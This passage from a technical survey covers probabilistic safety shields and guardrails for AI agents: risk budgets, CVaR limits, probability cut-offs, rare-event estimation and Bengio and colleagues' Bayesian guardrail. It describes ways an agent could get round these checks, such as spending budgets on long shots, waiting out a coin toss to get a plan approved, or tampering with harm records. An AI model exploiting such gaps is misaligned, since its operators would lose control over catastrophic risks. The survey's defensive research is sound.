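| Additive relative | 47.9% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 16.1% | 100% | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 76.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Online | 4.7% | 83.9% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
| Offline | 5.0% | 84.8% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Memoryless | 4.4% | 84.4% | 0% | 16.0% |

The online and offline shields used almost the whole limit without exceeding it. The additive relative shield was both safer and more permissive on the larger drone grid, but it had no effect on the power manager. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations, and an operator couldn't have known in advance which ones. The pessimistic shield barely differed from a strict one.

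The optimistic shield performed worst with the random agent. On the larger drone grid with a limit of 1%, that agent still crashed 78% of the time, and the shield never intervened. This is probably because the shield weights each path by its probability, and a random agent could have gone almost anywhere, so each path it takes is very improbable and adds almost nothing to the total.

On the smaller drone grid, the offline shield allowed 72% of a random agent's choices, no more than the strict shield did, even with a 20% limit and a log of a million steps. This is because its permissions apply to particular histories, which a random agent seldom repeats. An agent with open-ended tools would seldom repeat them either, so it would gain little from this method.

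Speed and memory are less of an obstacle. The online shield handled more than 700 decisions per second, and none of the shields used more than 500 megabytes of memory. But the largest environment had only 87,000 states, and the method requires a complete model with correct probabilities.

### Making the agent declare its risks

The impossibility proof depends on the shield not knowing what the agent would have done elsewhere. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by making the agent say so in advance. Their shield adds a risk budget *q* to the state, which is the highest probability of harm that the agent may still incur. Whenever the agent acts, it must also assign a budget *q*(*s*′) to every state it might reach next. The shield enforces two conditions:

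Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *q*(*s*′) ≤ *q*, and *q*(*s*′) ≥ *m*(*s*′) for every *s*′.

The first condition means the average of the new budgets can't exceed the current one. The second ensures the agent can stay within its budget whichever state it reaches next. Since *m* is 1 in an unsafe state, every chance of harm uses up some of the budget. On the four-step chain, the agent starts with *q* = 0.1. If it takes B, the first condition becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × *q*′ ≤ 0.1, so its budget for the remaining steps is 0 and it must take A from then on. If it takes A, it keeps the full 0.1 for later.

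In the two-room example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and has to divide it before the coin lands. It can assign 1 to either room and 0 to the other, but it can't assign 1 to both. The agent can therefore follow any policy that stays within the limit, and no others.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way stays within the limit during and after training. They also prove that the best policy under the shield is as good as the best safe policy without one, if the values of *m* are exact. Both results assume that the designer knows every probability that matters for safety.

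In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shielded agents kept the probability of harm within set limits, ranging from 0.1% to 5%, throughout training. In one task, the agent had to cross a grid containing lava. Each move had a 4% chance of going in a random direction, and the probability of falling in was limited to 1%. An unshielded agent immediately learned to go straight ahead, which was too risky. The shielded agent learned to use a bridge, though this took much longer. The researchers also tested a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states relevant to safety, so the method can handle models somewhat larger than toy examples.

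### Budgets without a model

In most real environments, the probabilities of outcomes are unknown. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) therefore replaces a model of the environment with a cost critic, a neural network that learns from experience to estimate the lowest future cost the agent can achieve after each action. The "cost" is a number that the environment assigns to unwanted events, and the budget limits its expected total.

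If the agent's proposed behaviour would exceed the budget, the ProSh shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest, with just enough probability to bring the expected cost back within the budget. The agent may still sometimes take the risky action.

The guarantee is weaker than the one that comes with a known model. If Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action, and γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less, then

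expected cost ≤ budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which is as large as the whole budget in several of the ProSh tests. Since Δ is the largest error anywhere, a critic that is accurate in ordinary situations but wrong about one rare disaster gives little assurance. Discounting is another weakness, because a cost 500 steps in the future counts for less than 1% of its size. The shield could therefore give almost no weight to the harm from a venture that takes months to fail.

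The proof that the shield still allows the best safe policy covers only deterministic environments, in which each action has a single possible result. Even so, ProSh performed well in six simulated robot tasks. It kept costs below the limit from the start in two tasks and after a short initial period in two more. In the other two, where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, the average cost was within the limit, but the cost varied between runs and sometimes exceeded it. Most of the competing methods exceeded the limit more often or by more, and the one that was consistently safe earned very little reward in the two hazard tasks.

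### What a limit does to a plan made of many small risks

Suppose an agent plans 200 trades with the client's account, each with a 0.1% chance of ruining the client. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18%. A shield that limits each trade to a 1% risk allows all of them. A shield with a risk budget of 5% for the whole plan allows 51 trades and blocks the 52nd, after which the agent can take only the safest action available.

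That protection lasts only while the shield keeps a running total of the risk. If a 5% budget resets every day, the chance of ruin can reach 79% after 30 days. Risk also adds up when several agents have separate budgets for the same account. The operator needs a single budget that covers everything that could cause the harm, over the whole period that matters.

A budget also leaves the agent free to choose which risks to take. An agent that maximises expected value will use its budget where the gain is largest relative to the risk, which favours long shots. Take the original venture, with its 99.9% chance of ruin and expected gain of $1,001,000, and a budget of 5%. The agent can't choose the venture outright, but it can choose it with probability 0.05 and buy the safe bond otherwise. The chance of ruin is then just under 5%, and the expected gain is about $59,550, compared with $10,000 for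 the bond alone. If the agent did propose the venture outright, ProSh would produce much the same mixture. In both cases, the budget makes the agent less likely to take the venture but doesn't reduce the 99.9% chance of ruin when it does.

A limit on the risk of each action closes this gap, as long as the shield applies it to the action the agent is about to take and not to the random mixture from which that action was drawn. The shield then blocks the venture every time it comes up. It also blocks an action certain to cause disaster, even in an unlikely situation where a budget would permit it. An operator who wants to stop both a single high-risk action and a long series of low-risk ones therefore needs a limit on each action and a limit on the running total.

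## How a shield can take the size of the stakes into account

A limit on the probability of harm treats every unsafe outcome alike. If "unsafe" means losing more than $1,000, a 1% chance of losing $2,000 counts the same as a 1% chance of losing $2 billion. To tell them apart, the shield has to value each outcome and then reduce the whole range of outcomes to one figure. Three invented plans show how much depends on the choice of figure:

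- S, a safe plan, gains $10 for certain.
- L, a long shot, gains $1,000,000 with probability 0.0001 and otherwise loses $20.
- H, a plan with a tail harm, gains $50 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise loses $100,000.

An agent that maximises expected value ranks L highest and S lowest. A shield that allows up to a 1% chance of losing more than $1,000 lets all three through.

| Measure | S | L | H |
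|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $10 | $80 | $40 |
| Chance of losing more than $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Expected loss | 0 | $20 | $10 |
| 5% quantile | $10 | −$20 | $50 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | $10 | −$20 | −$150 |
| Expected value without outcomes rarer than 0.1% | $10 | −$20 | $50 |

### Expected loss, quantiles and CVaR

Expected loss is the average loss, with every gain counted as zero. Budgets on expected cost, such as the one in the ProSh shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, work in a similar way. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a softer version, which makes an action less likely if its predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget. This version doesn't forbid the action, because the prediction comes from a learned model.

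Larger losses now count for more, but only in proportion to their size. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000 has the same expected loss as a certain cost of $10. A limit low enough to stop H would therefore also stop L and any plan with a certain cost of $10.

The 5% quantile, which banks call value at risk, is the lowest value *z* for which the chance of doing no better than *z* is at least 5%. For H it is a gain of $50, because the disaster takes up only the worst 0.01% of cases. It would still be $50 if the disaster cost $100 billion. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, point out that a limit on a quantile is equivalent to a limit on a probability. In their example, one controller costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. A rule based on the 30% quantile compares 2 with 1.99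 and picks the second controller.

Quantiles also hide risks that build up across plans. If an agent runs 512 independent copies of H, the 5% quantile of the total is a gain of $25,600. With one more copy, the chance of at least one disaster reaches 5%, and the quantile drops to a loss of $74,400.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in a stated worst fraction of cases. In H's worst 5%, the disaster fills 0.01 percentage points and ordinary gains of $50 fill the other 4.99, so the CVaR is

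(0.0001 × (−$100,000) + 0.0499 × $50) / 0.05 ≈ −$150.

*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) gives a general formula that also covers cases like this, where the edge of the worst 5% falls among identical outcomes:

CVaR<sub>α</sub>(*X*) = max over *ν* of { *ν* − (1/α) · E[max(*ν* − *X*, 0)] }.

Here *X* is the outcome and α is the fraction. For H, the best *ν* is 50, which gives 50 − 20 × 10.005, or about −150 again. A shield that requires a worst-5% CVaR of at least −$100 blocks H and allows S.

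The factor of 20 is 1/α, the most by which CVaR can multiply the weight of a rare loss. The designer's choice of α therefore matters as much as the limit. H's CVaR is about −$50 for the worst 10% of cases, −$950 for the worst 1% and −$100,000 for the worst 0.01%.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend a family of measures that includes CVaR, and note that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, switched from quantiles to CVaR for market risk in 2014. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) puts CVaR into the agent's training instead of a shield. The simulated robot reached its goal more often and collided less than versions that ignored risk. But CVaR is only as accurate as the estimate of how likely the disaster is, which is hard to get for rare disasters.

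### Why limits on losses let long shots through

None of these limits necessarily stops L, because its worst outcome is a loss of $20, and any limit that allows an ordinary $20 expense also allows L. The losses add up, as they do with the lottery tickets that a strict shield permits. After 1,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that the agent has won nothing and lost $20,000.

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum chance of success. For example, the shield might block any plan with less than a 1% chance of ending in a gain, which would stop L. But the agent could get past this rule by adding a 2% chance of gaining $1 to L.

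A probability cut-off is harder to evade. The shield leaves out every outcome less likely than some threshold, rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, and blocks the plan if the resulting expected value is negative. With a threshold of 0.1%, L is worth −$20, and the version with the extra $1 prize is worth about −$19.60.

Razdan (2026), in *Bounding the Long Tail*, proposes cut-offs as a defence against people who exploit AI agents with false promises. Suppose an agent values some harmful act at −$1,000, and a stranger offers a reward *R* for it. If the agent thinks the offer is genuine with probability *p*, the act has an expected value of

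*p* × *R* − $1,000.

However small *p* is, the stranger can make this positive by promising a large enough reward, and can do so without spending anything. If *p* is one in a billion, a promise of $2 trillion is enough. An agent with a probability cut-off above one in a billion ignores the offer, whatever the amount.

Razdan acknowledges that a bounded utility function would also work, but prefers the cut-off because it leaves the agent's goals alone, whereas a bound changes the agent's values to suit the theory. The cut-off also suits a shield because the operator can apply it from outside, without knowing or altering the agent's utility function.

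### Where to draw the line

Razdan ties the threshold to the agent's own failure rate, to answer the objection that choosing 0.1% over 0.2% would be arbitrary, as would any other threshold. The failure rate is the probability that faulty hardware, corrupted software or deception has made the agent misjudge the situation completely. Razdan argues that if something is less likely than such a failure, the failure better explains any apparent evidence for it, and no further evidence can change this.

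This goes too far. Any particular sequence of 40 coin tosses has a probability below one in a trillion, yet an agent that watches the tosses should believe the sequence it sees, because a malfunction would hardly ever produce that same sequence. The proposal also does little about L. Razdan suggests that a well-designed system might have a failure rate of one in ten billion or less, and L's chance of success is a million times higher than that. An unreliable agent would have a higher threshold, which is sensible if it ignores only unlikely gains but alarming if it also ignores unlikely harms.

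Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* bases the threshold on the quality of the evidence. A ruler marked in centimetres can't show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide. Similarly, the evidence about a stranger's promise can't distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion, or from zero. When the evidence can't distinguish a probability from zero, an agent may treat it as zero. Rethink Priorities concedes that the threshold is still somewhat arbitrary, because someone has to decide how much uncertainty is enough.

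It also describes a more practical approach by the philosopher Bradley Monton, who derives a threshold from his judgement about a particular case. He would pay $50 to play the St. Petersburg game, which implies a threshold between 1 in 2<sup>50</sup> and 1 in 2<sup>51</sup>. An operator could set a shield's threshold in the same way, by deciding which sample plans to allow. That threshold would be no more arbitrary than a 1% limit on ruin or the choice of 5% for CVaR.

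### Splitting outcomes and small changes in probability

A more technical objection is that the result can depend on how finely the shield describes the outcomes. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of losing between $50,000 and $150,000. If the shield records losses to the nearest dollar, it sees about 100,000 outcomes, each with a probability of one in a million, and a 0.1% cut-off discards them all. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) argues that such thresholds either ignore risks that matter, even a person's certain death, or are unusable for anyone with ordinary limits on information and reasoning.

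*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) discusses a repair called tail discounting. It ranks the outcomes from best to worst and removes a fixed share of probability from each end, such as the best and worst 0.1%. Splitting an outcome into smaller pieces no longer makes a difference, but the method still removes the prize in L.

Tail discounting fails, however, when the long shot is a small change to a moderate probability. Suppose a client has a 50% chance of winning a contract worth $1,000,000, and the agent can spend $20 to raise that chance by 0.01 percentage points. The expected gain is $80, as in L, but winning and losing each have a probability of about 50%, so tail discounting discards neither. Tarsney argues that real decisions usually look like this. A single vote, for example, slightly changes the chances of a candidate who could plausibly win or lose without it.

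Tarsney proves that a rule that refuses all such trades, always preferring a sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, leads to circular preferences. In dollars, the proof works roughly like this. Before drawing a number from 1 to 10,000, someone offers the agent 10,000 deals. Each deal pays $1 for certain, but deal 1 costs $10,001 if the number is 1, deal 2 costs $10,001 if it is 2, and so on. An agent that ignores 1 in 10,000 chances accepts every deal. Together the deals pay $10,000 and cost $10,001, so the agent loses $1 whichever number comes up. A shield that judges each deal separately would approve them all too, so it has to judge new deals together with those the agent has already accepted.

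### Ignoring gains but not harms

The worst flaw of a cut-off in a safety device is that it can make the device ignore unlikely disasters. With a threshold of 0.1%, H is worth $50 and looks better than S. Rethink Priorities discusses a larger case, from the philosophers Richard Chappell and Petra Kosonen, in which an asteroid threatens all life on Earth. A billion people could each build a missile with a one in a billion chance of deflecting it. If they all did, the chance of success would be about 63%. But if everyone ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody builds one.

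Razdan replies that most catastrophic risks have probabilities far above a realistic cut-off, and that specialists can study the exceptions separately. That may be true of a cut-off at one in ten billion, but a cut-off high enough to stop L also leaves out the disaster in H.

A better solution is to ignore small chances of gain but not small chances of harm. Rethink Priorities supports this kind of unequal treatment when underestimating a probability would do more damage than overestimating it. The shield then values L at −$20 and blocks it. H keeps its full expected value of $40, so the shield also needs the CVaR limit to block it.

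Even this rule can go wrong if the shield evaluates a plan in isolation. Suppose the client's house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down, at a cost of $1,000,000. Fire insurance for $20 has almost the same payoffs as L, so the cut-off would block it. The shield has to compare the client's whole position with and without the policy. The worst-5% CVaR is −$2,000 without it and −$20 with it.

But if the shield counts unlikely harms from doing nothing, a stranger can exploit it with a threat instead of a promise. When someone says "Pay me $20 or I will destroy your company", paying can look like buying insurance, even if the shield gives the threat only a tiny probability. Fire statistics support a figure of 1 in 10,000, but nothing supports a precise figure for the threat. The shield could count unlikely harms from inaction only when it has data on how often they happen, though it would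 then overlook dangers without a track record.

### When a risk measure changes its verdict

A shield can calculate a plan's CVaR once at the start or recalculate it before each action, and the answers may conflict. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example using the worst 10% of cases. The agent's first move gains 2 points with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a fork. At the fork, the cautious option always yields 0 points, while the bold option gains 1 point with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1.

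| Choice at the fork | CVaR at the start | CVaR at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 |
| Bold | 0.7 | −2 |

Measured from the start, the worst 10% of cases are those that reach the fork, so the bold plan's CVaR is the average result of the bold option, 0.7. Measured at the fork, the worst 10% of cases all lose 2, so the CVaR is −2. A shield that requires a CVaR of at least −1 would therefore approve the bold plan at the start and override it at the fork.

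Conversely, Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan that looks unacceptable at the start but acceptable one step later, whatever happens in between. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a coin toss decides between two sets of equally likely results, −10, 14 and 16 for heads or −30, 34 and 34 for tails. The shield measures risk by averaging the worst two-thirds of the possible results. After the toss, this average is 2 either way. Before the toss, the worst four of the six results are −30, −10, 14 and 16, which average −2.5. If the shield requires an average of at least zero, the agent can get the plan approved just by waiting for the toss. According to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011), practitioners commonly recalculate risk in this way.

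One solution is to keep the original calculation but adjust the fraction as events unfold. At the fork, the shield would widen the fraction from 10% to 100%, because every case in the original 10% leads there. The bold option then scores 0.7, as planned. The drawback, which *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) also notes, is that the right decision depends on the agent's history as well as its current state.

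Another drawback is that bad luck can make the rule more tolerant of risk. Gagne and Dayan simulated an agent on a grid that gained 3 points for reaching a goal, lost 2 for quitting and lost 15 for falling into lava. An agent that kept to its original calculation continued towards the goal even after slipping to the edge of the lava, whereas one that started there with the same attitude to risk would have tried to quit.

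Majumdar and Pavone prefer a nested measure, which applies CVaR at each step to the CVaR of the next step, through to the end of the plan. Its results are consistent over time, but they are harder to interpret and can be extremely cautious. In a variant of the example with the fork, Gagne and Dayan added a loss of 5 points at the end of a chain of 10% chances, so that its probability from the start was 1 in 10,000. At each step, the worst 10% of cases all continued towards this loss, so the nested measure treated it as certain. The agent accepted a sure loss of 4 to avoid it. Over a plan with dozens of steps, a nested shield could become almost as restrictive as a strict one.

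Consistency alone doesn't identify the right measure. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that for any policy that no other policy beats in every respect, there is a nested measure under which that policy is consistent. Expected loss is also consistent, because the average of the later averages equals the overall average, but it gives H's disaster no extra weight. If the agent can stop at any point without much harm, recalculating CVaR before each action may be good enough, since the worst result of a changed verdict is an abandoned plan. Recalculating is much riskier when a plan is dangerous to leave half finished.

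## Estimating the probability of outcomes that almost never happen

Limits on ruin, expected loss and CVaR all need probabilities, and the examples so far gave them. Plan H, for instance, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000. An operator who didn't know that probability would have to estimate it, and might see the plan succeed thousands of times before the first $100,000 loss.

### How many trials a small probability takes

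Suppose a plan has run *n* times without harm, and the runs were independent and took place under the same conditions. If the true probability of harm in each run is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Runs without harm | 95% upper bound on the probability of harm |
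|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Real systems often have records near the top of this table. For example, *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor that predicts whether an agent is about to break a safety rule, learned its model of each driving scenario from 30 simulated runs.

Even 3,000 clean runs would not be enough to show that plan H makes money on average. They would not rule out a 0.1% chance of disaster, and at that rate the plan loses about $50 on average. Showing with 95% confidence that H makes money on average takes about 6,000 clean runs, and there is a 45% chance that the disaster happens within that many runs.

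### Breaking a disaster into common steps

A model can give a tighter bound than 3/*n* if the disaster is a chain of events that are each fairly common. The drone that flew east from cell 1A crashed only after three unlucky gusts, which had a probability of about 1 in 8,400. Confirming that by counting crashes would take about 25,000 flights, but a few thousand moves are enough to measure a 5% chance of a gust, and the model can calculate the probability of a crash from that.

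The calculation is only as accurate as the model's assumptions about how the steps are connected. If gusts come in storms, so that each gust has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the probability of three in a row is 1 in 80 instead of 1 in 8,000. An MDP can represent this only if its states record whether there is a storm.

The probability of each step is also uncertain. An interval MDP therefore gives each one a range instead of a single figure. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build these ranges from a fixed set of past data. If the data contain *N* uses of an action in some state, the range for each possible result extends on either side of its estimated probability by

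√( ln(2/τ) / 2*N* ),

where τ is the accepted chance that this particular range is wrong. A model with 1,000 separate 95% ranges could easily contain dozens of wrong ones. Galesloot and colleagues therefore divide the total accepted chance of error by the number of ranges, so that all of them hold together with the stated confidence.

This formula is simple but needs too many trials for rare events, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of *N*. Even a single 95% range would need about 1.8 trillion trials for a margin of one in a million. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is much tighter near zero. For a result that never occurred in *N* trials, its upper end is about ln(2/τ)/*N*, a stricter version of the 3/*n* rule. With 1,000 ranges and an overall confidence of 95%,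 this comes to 10.6/*N*, so after 20,000 trials without a disaster, the shield must still allow for a probability of up to about 1 in 1,900. Raising the overall confidence from 95% to 99.9999% only doubles the number of trials needed for the same upper end.

### Shields that assume the worst within the ranges

A robust shield calculates each action's risk using the most harmful probabilities that the ranges allow. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the shield blocks it.

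Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine this with a risk budget that the agent divides among possible next states. They prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit in the real environment, with the chosen level of confidence. The shield also allows every policy that would be safe under all the probabilities in the ranges, so it is no stricter than necessary given the data.

The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required level of safety, and the agents' rewards approached those under a fully known model as the number of samples increased. A shield that used single probability estimates instead of ranges often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when samples were few. With very little data, the ranges were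 sometimes so wide that no robust shield could be built. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 18%, so the assurance of safety comes mainly from the proof.

The proof also requires the designer either to know in advance which results can occur or to assume that every possible result has at least some minimum probability. This is because no number of trials can show that a result is impossible, since it might just be rarer than anything in the data. Setting the minimum at 1 in 1,000 would assume that one-in-a-million disasters cannot happen, even if those are the disasters the operator is worried about.

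Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designer knows the possible results and which states are unsafe. They used their shield to improve an existing policy from recorded data, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than the unshielded runs as a whole. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, agents with little data learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal.

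In some tasks, more data made the shielded version of the original policy perform worse. The limit on risk was 20% in most tasks, and wide probability ranges had kept the agent well below it. As more data narrowed the ranges, the shield began to allow actions whose real risk was closer to 20%. A limit that seems to work during early testing may therefore be too loose once the shield has learned more.

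### Learning the probabilities while the agent acts

When there is no past data, the shield has to learn along with the agent. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start with wide ranges, record what happens and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. They too assume that the designer knows which outcomes are possible.

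In a task called crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. Unshielded agents took the risky road and ended up in an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes. The adaptive shield reduced this to zero, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, it allowed the risky road, and the agent ended up in an unsafe state as often as it did without a shield.

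In another task, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well. Without a shield, 99.2% of episodes were unsafe. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%, and the agent earned an average reward of 8.27. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent was about as safe and earned 19.86, so lacking those probabilities reduced its reward by more than half.

A robust shield can also block the exploration it needs. It can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried, so it may block a safe action forever. Brorholt and colleagues address this by letting the agent take a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it. This is acceptable in a simulator, but with a client's money, the exploration could cause the disaster the shield is meant to prevent.

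Assuming the worst didn't always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task with a 5% limit on risk, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found a mediocre route early and flown it often, which narrowed the ranges there and made the route look safer than the alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on it. More frequent updates made this worse. When the shield changed every 250 episodes, 12.9% of episodes were unsafe. These figures come from the study's default method of updating the ranges, which has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. The method with a guarantee needed more data and sometimes left the ranges too wide to be useful.

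### Extrapolating from large losses

Extreme-value theory estimates the chance of huge losses from losses that are merely large. It relies on a theorem that holds for a wide class of distributions: above a high enough threshold, the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means that extreme losses are more common. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, apply the theorem in four steps:

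1. Choose a threshold *u*.
2. Subtract *u* from every loss above it.
3. Fit σ and ξ to the results.
4. Use the fitted curve to estimate the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases.

If *X* is the loss and *s* is the probability of a loss above *u* divided by α, the last step gives

CVaR<sub>α</sub> ≈ *u* + σ/(1 − ξ) · [1 + (*s*<sup>ξ</sup> − 1)/ξ],

for ξ between 0 and 1. The same curve gives the probability of any particular large loss *x*:

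P(*X* > *x*) ≈ P(*X* > *u*) · (1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>.

Suppose 100 of an agent's 2,000 trades lost more than $1,000, and these losses exceeded $1,000 by an average of $1,000. The table shows the results for three values of ξ, with σ chosen to match that average excess.

| ξ | Average loss in the worst 0.2% of cases | Chance of losing more than $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $6,500 | 1 in 226 million |
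| 0.4 | $8,600 | 1 in 735,000 |
| 0.6 | $11,800 | 1 in 84,000 |

With only 100 large losses to fit, an error of 0.2 in ξ is quite possible. Across the table, the average loss in the worst 0.2% of cases changes by less than a factor of two, but the chance of losing more than $100,000 changes by a factor of about 2,700. The method is therefore much more useful for estimating risks slightly beyond the data than far beyond it.

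If the threshold is too low, the theorem may not apply, and if it is too high, few losses remain to fit. Davar and colleagues use a program that tests 20 thresholds and falls back on the ordinary average if none gives an acceptable fit.

Their work is about training an agent rather than building a shield, but a shield with a CVaR limit could use the same estimate. In one experiment, the agent had to minimise the average of the worst 0.2% of costs from samples of 2,000, so the ordinary estimate used only four observations. The extreme-value method approached the best policy faster, especially when extreme costs were more common. However, the costs were drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution, which is the same type of curve the method fits.

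A more realistic test involved a bank that had sold a stock option and wanted to limit its losses. The extreme-value method again had smaller errors than ordinary averaging, and its advantage was greater with 1,000 simulated price paths than with 10,000. But neither method reached the true optimum, which the researchers had calculated from a million paths for each candidate policy.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extended the method to neural networks. They trained two networks to hedge an option on a stock that occasionally jumps in price, one with the extreme-value estimate and one with the ordinary estimate. On 100,000 new price paths, the networks did almost equally well. The difference appeared on 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1%:

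| Hedging loss on the extreme paths | Ordinary estimate | Extreme-value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The advantage persisted when the networks trained on 50,000 paths instead of 400,000. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the result doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk, since such paths are rare. They also note that passing a statistical test of fit doesn't prove that the tail has the assumed shape.

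These methods work for market losses because a crash resembles an ordinary bad day on a larger scale. Plan H provides no data to fit because it produces no progressively worse results short of disaster. The same problem arises when a coding agent has an administrator role that is harmless until someone steals the password.

### Giving cautious theories a veto

A Bayesian guardrail starts from a list of theories about how the world works, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The usual way to estimate risk is to average the theories' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes using the highest risk that any sufficiently plausible theory predicts, and rejecting the action if that risk is above a set limit.

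To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction β of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories about a proposed investment:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 20% | 0.2% |
| C | 9% | 30% |
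| D | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average is 3.7%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit that uses this average would allow the investment. With β = 0.05, the cautious guardrail keeps A, B and C but not D. Its estimate is 30%, so it rejects the investment.

Bengio and colleagues prove the following bound. If π is the prior probability of the true theory and β < δ · π, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

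true probability of harm ≤ highest probability predicted by any theory the guardrail keeps,

for every action at every time. This is because evidence seldom counts heavily against the truth. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, its probability is greater than β, so the guardrail keeps it. The data don't have to be independent or come from unchanging conditions.

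The drawback of this guarantee is extreme caution. If π is about 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, β must be below roughly 1 in 20,000. Theory D is then also enough for a veto, and the estimated risk is 90%.

This caution also makes large samples necessary again. Suppose a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster under one theory and no chance under a rival theory. If both theories start out equally likely, it takes about 9,900 runs without a disaster to bring the probability of the first theory below 1 in 20,000. If the first theory instead predicts a one-in-a-million chance, it takes about 9.9 million. The Bayesian method can still need less data when its theories connect different actions, because evidence about one action then helps predict the results of another.

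The experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows the same trade-off. An agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 possible theories. With a very small β, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions and rewards were both rare. With β near 1, it seldom intervened, and the agent often caused an explosion. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a risk of up to 10% for each action, because the risks add up over 25 turns.

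The bound also requires the true theory to be on the list, and the guardrail to calculate every probability exactly. Nobody can do this for the open world. Bengio and colleagues list six open problems:

- limiting how often the guardrail rejects harmless actions
- calculating the theories' probabilities efficiently
- finding the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough to check each action
- working with partial theories, since a complete one would be too large
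- turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability
- correcting for errors in the learned estimates, including loopholes that the agent may have learned to exploit

A related difficulty is that the data record only detected harm. A theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well until the recording fails. If β is small enough, the cautious guardrail is likely to keep both theories. It can then block an agent's first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

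### Later work on the Bayesian guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a larger version called Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm. The paper acknowledges that very unlikely situations are a problem for this approach. The probability of harm given a situation is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the situation, so it is undefined if the situation has zero probability. The paper suggests that the system reject questions about situations it considers too improbable, especially if harm could result.

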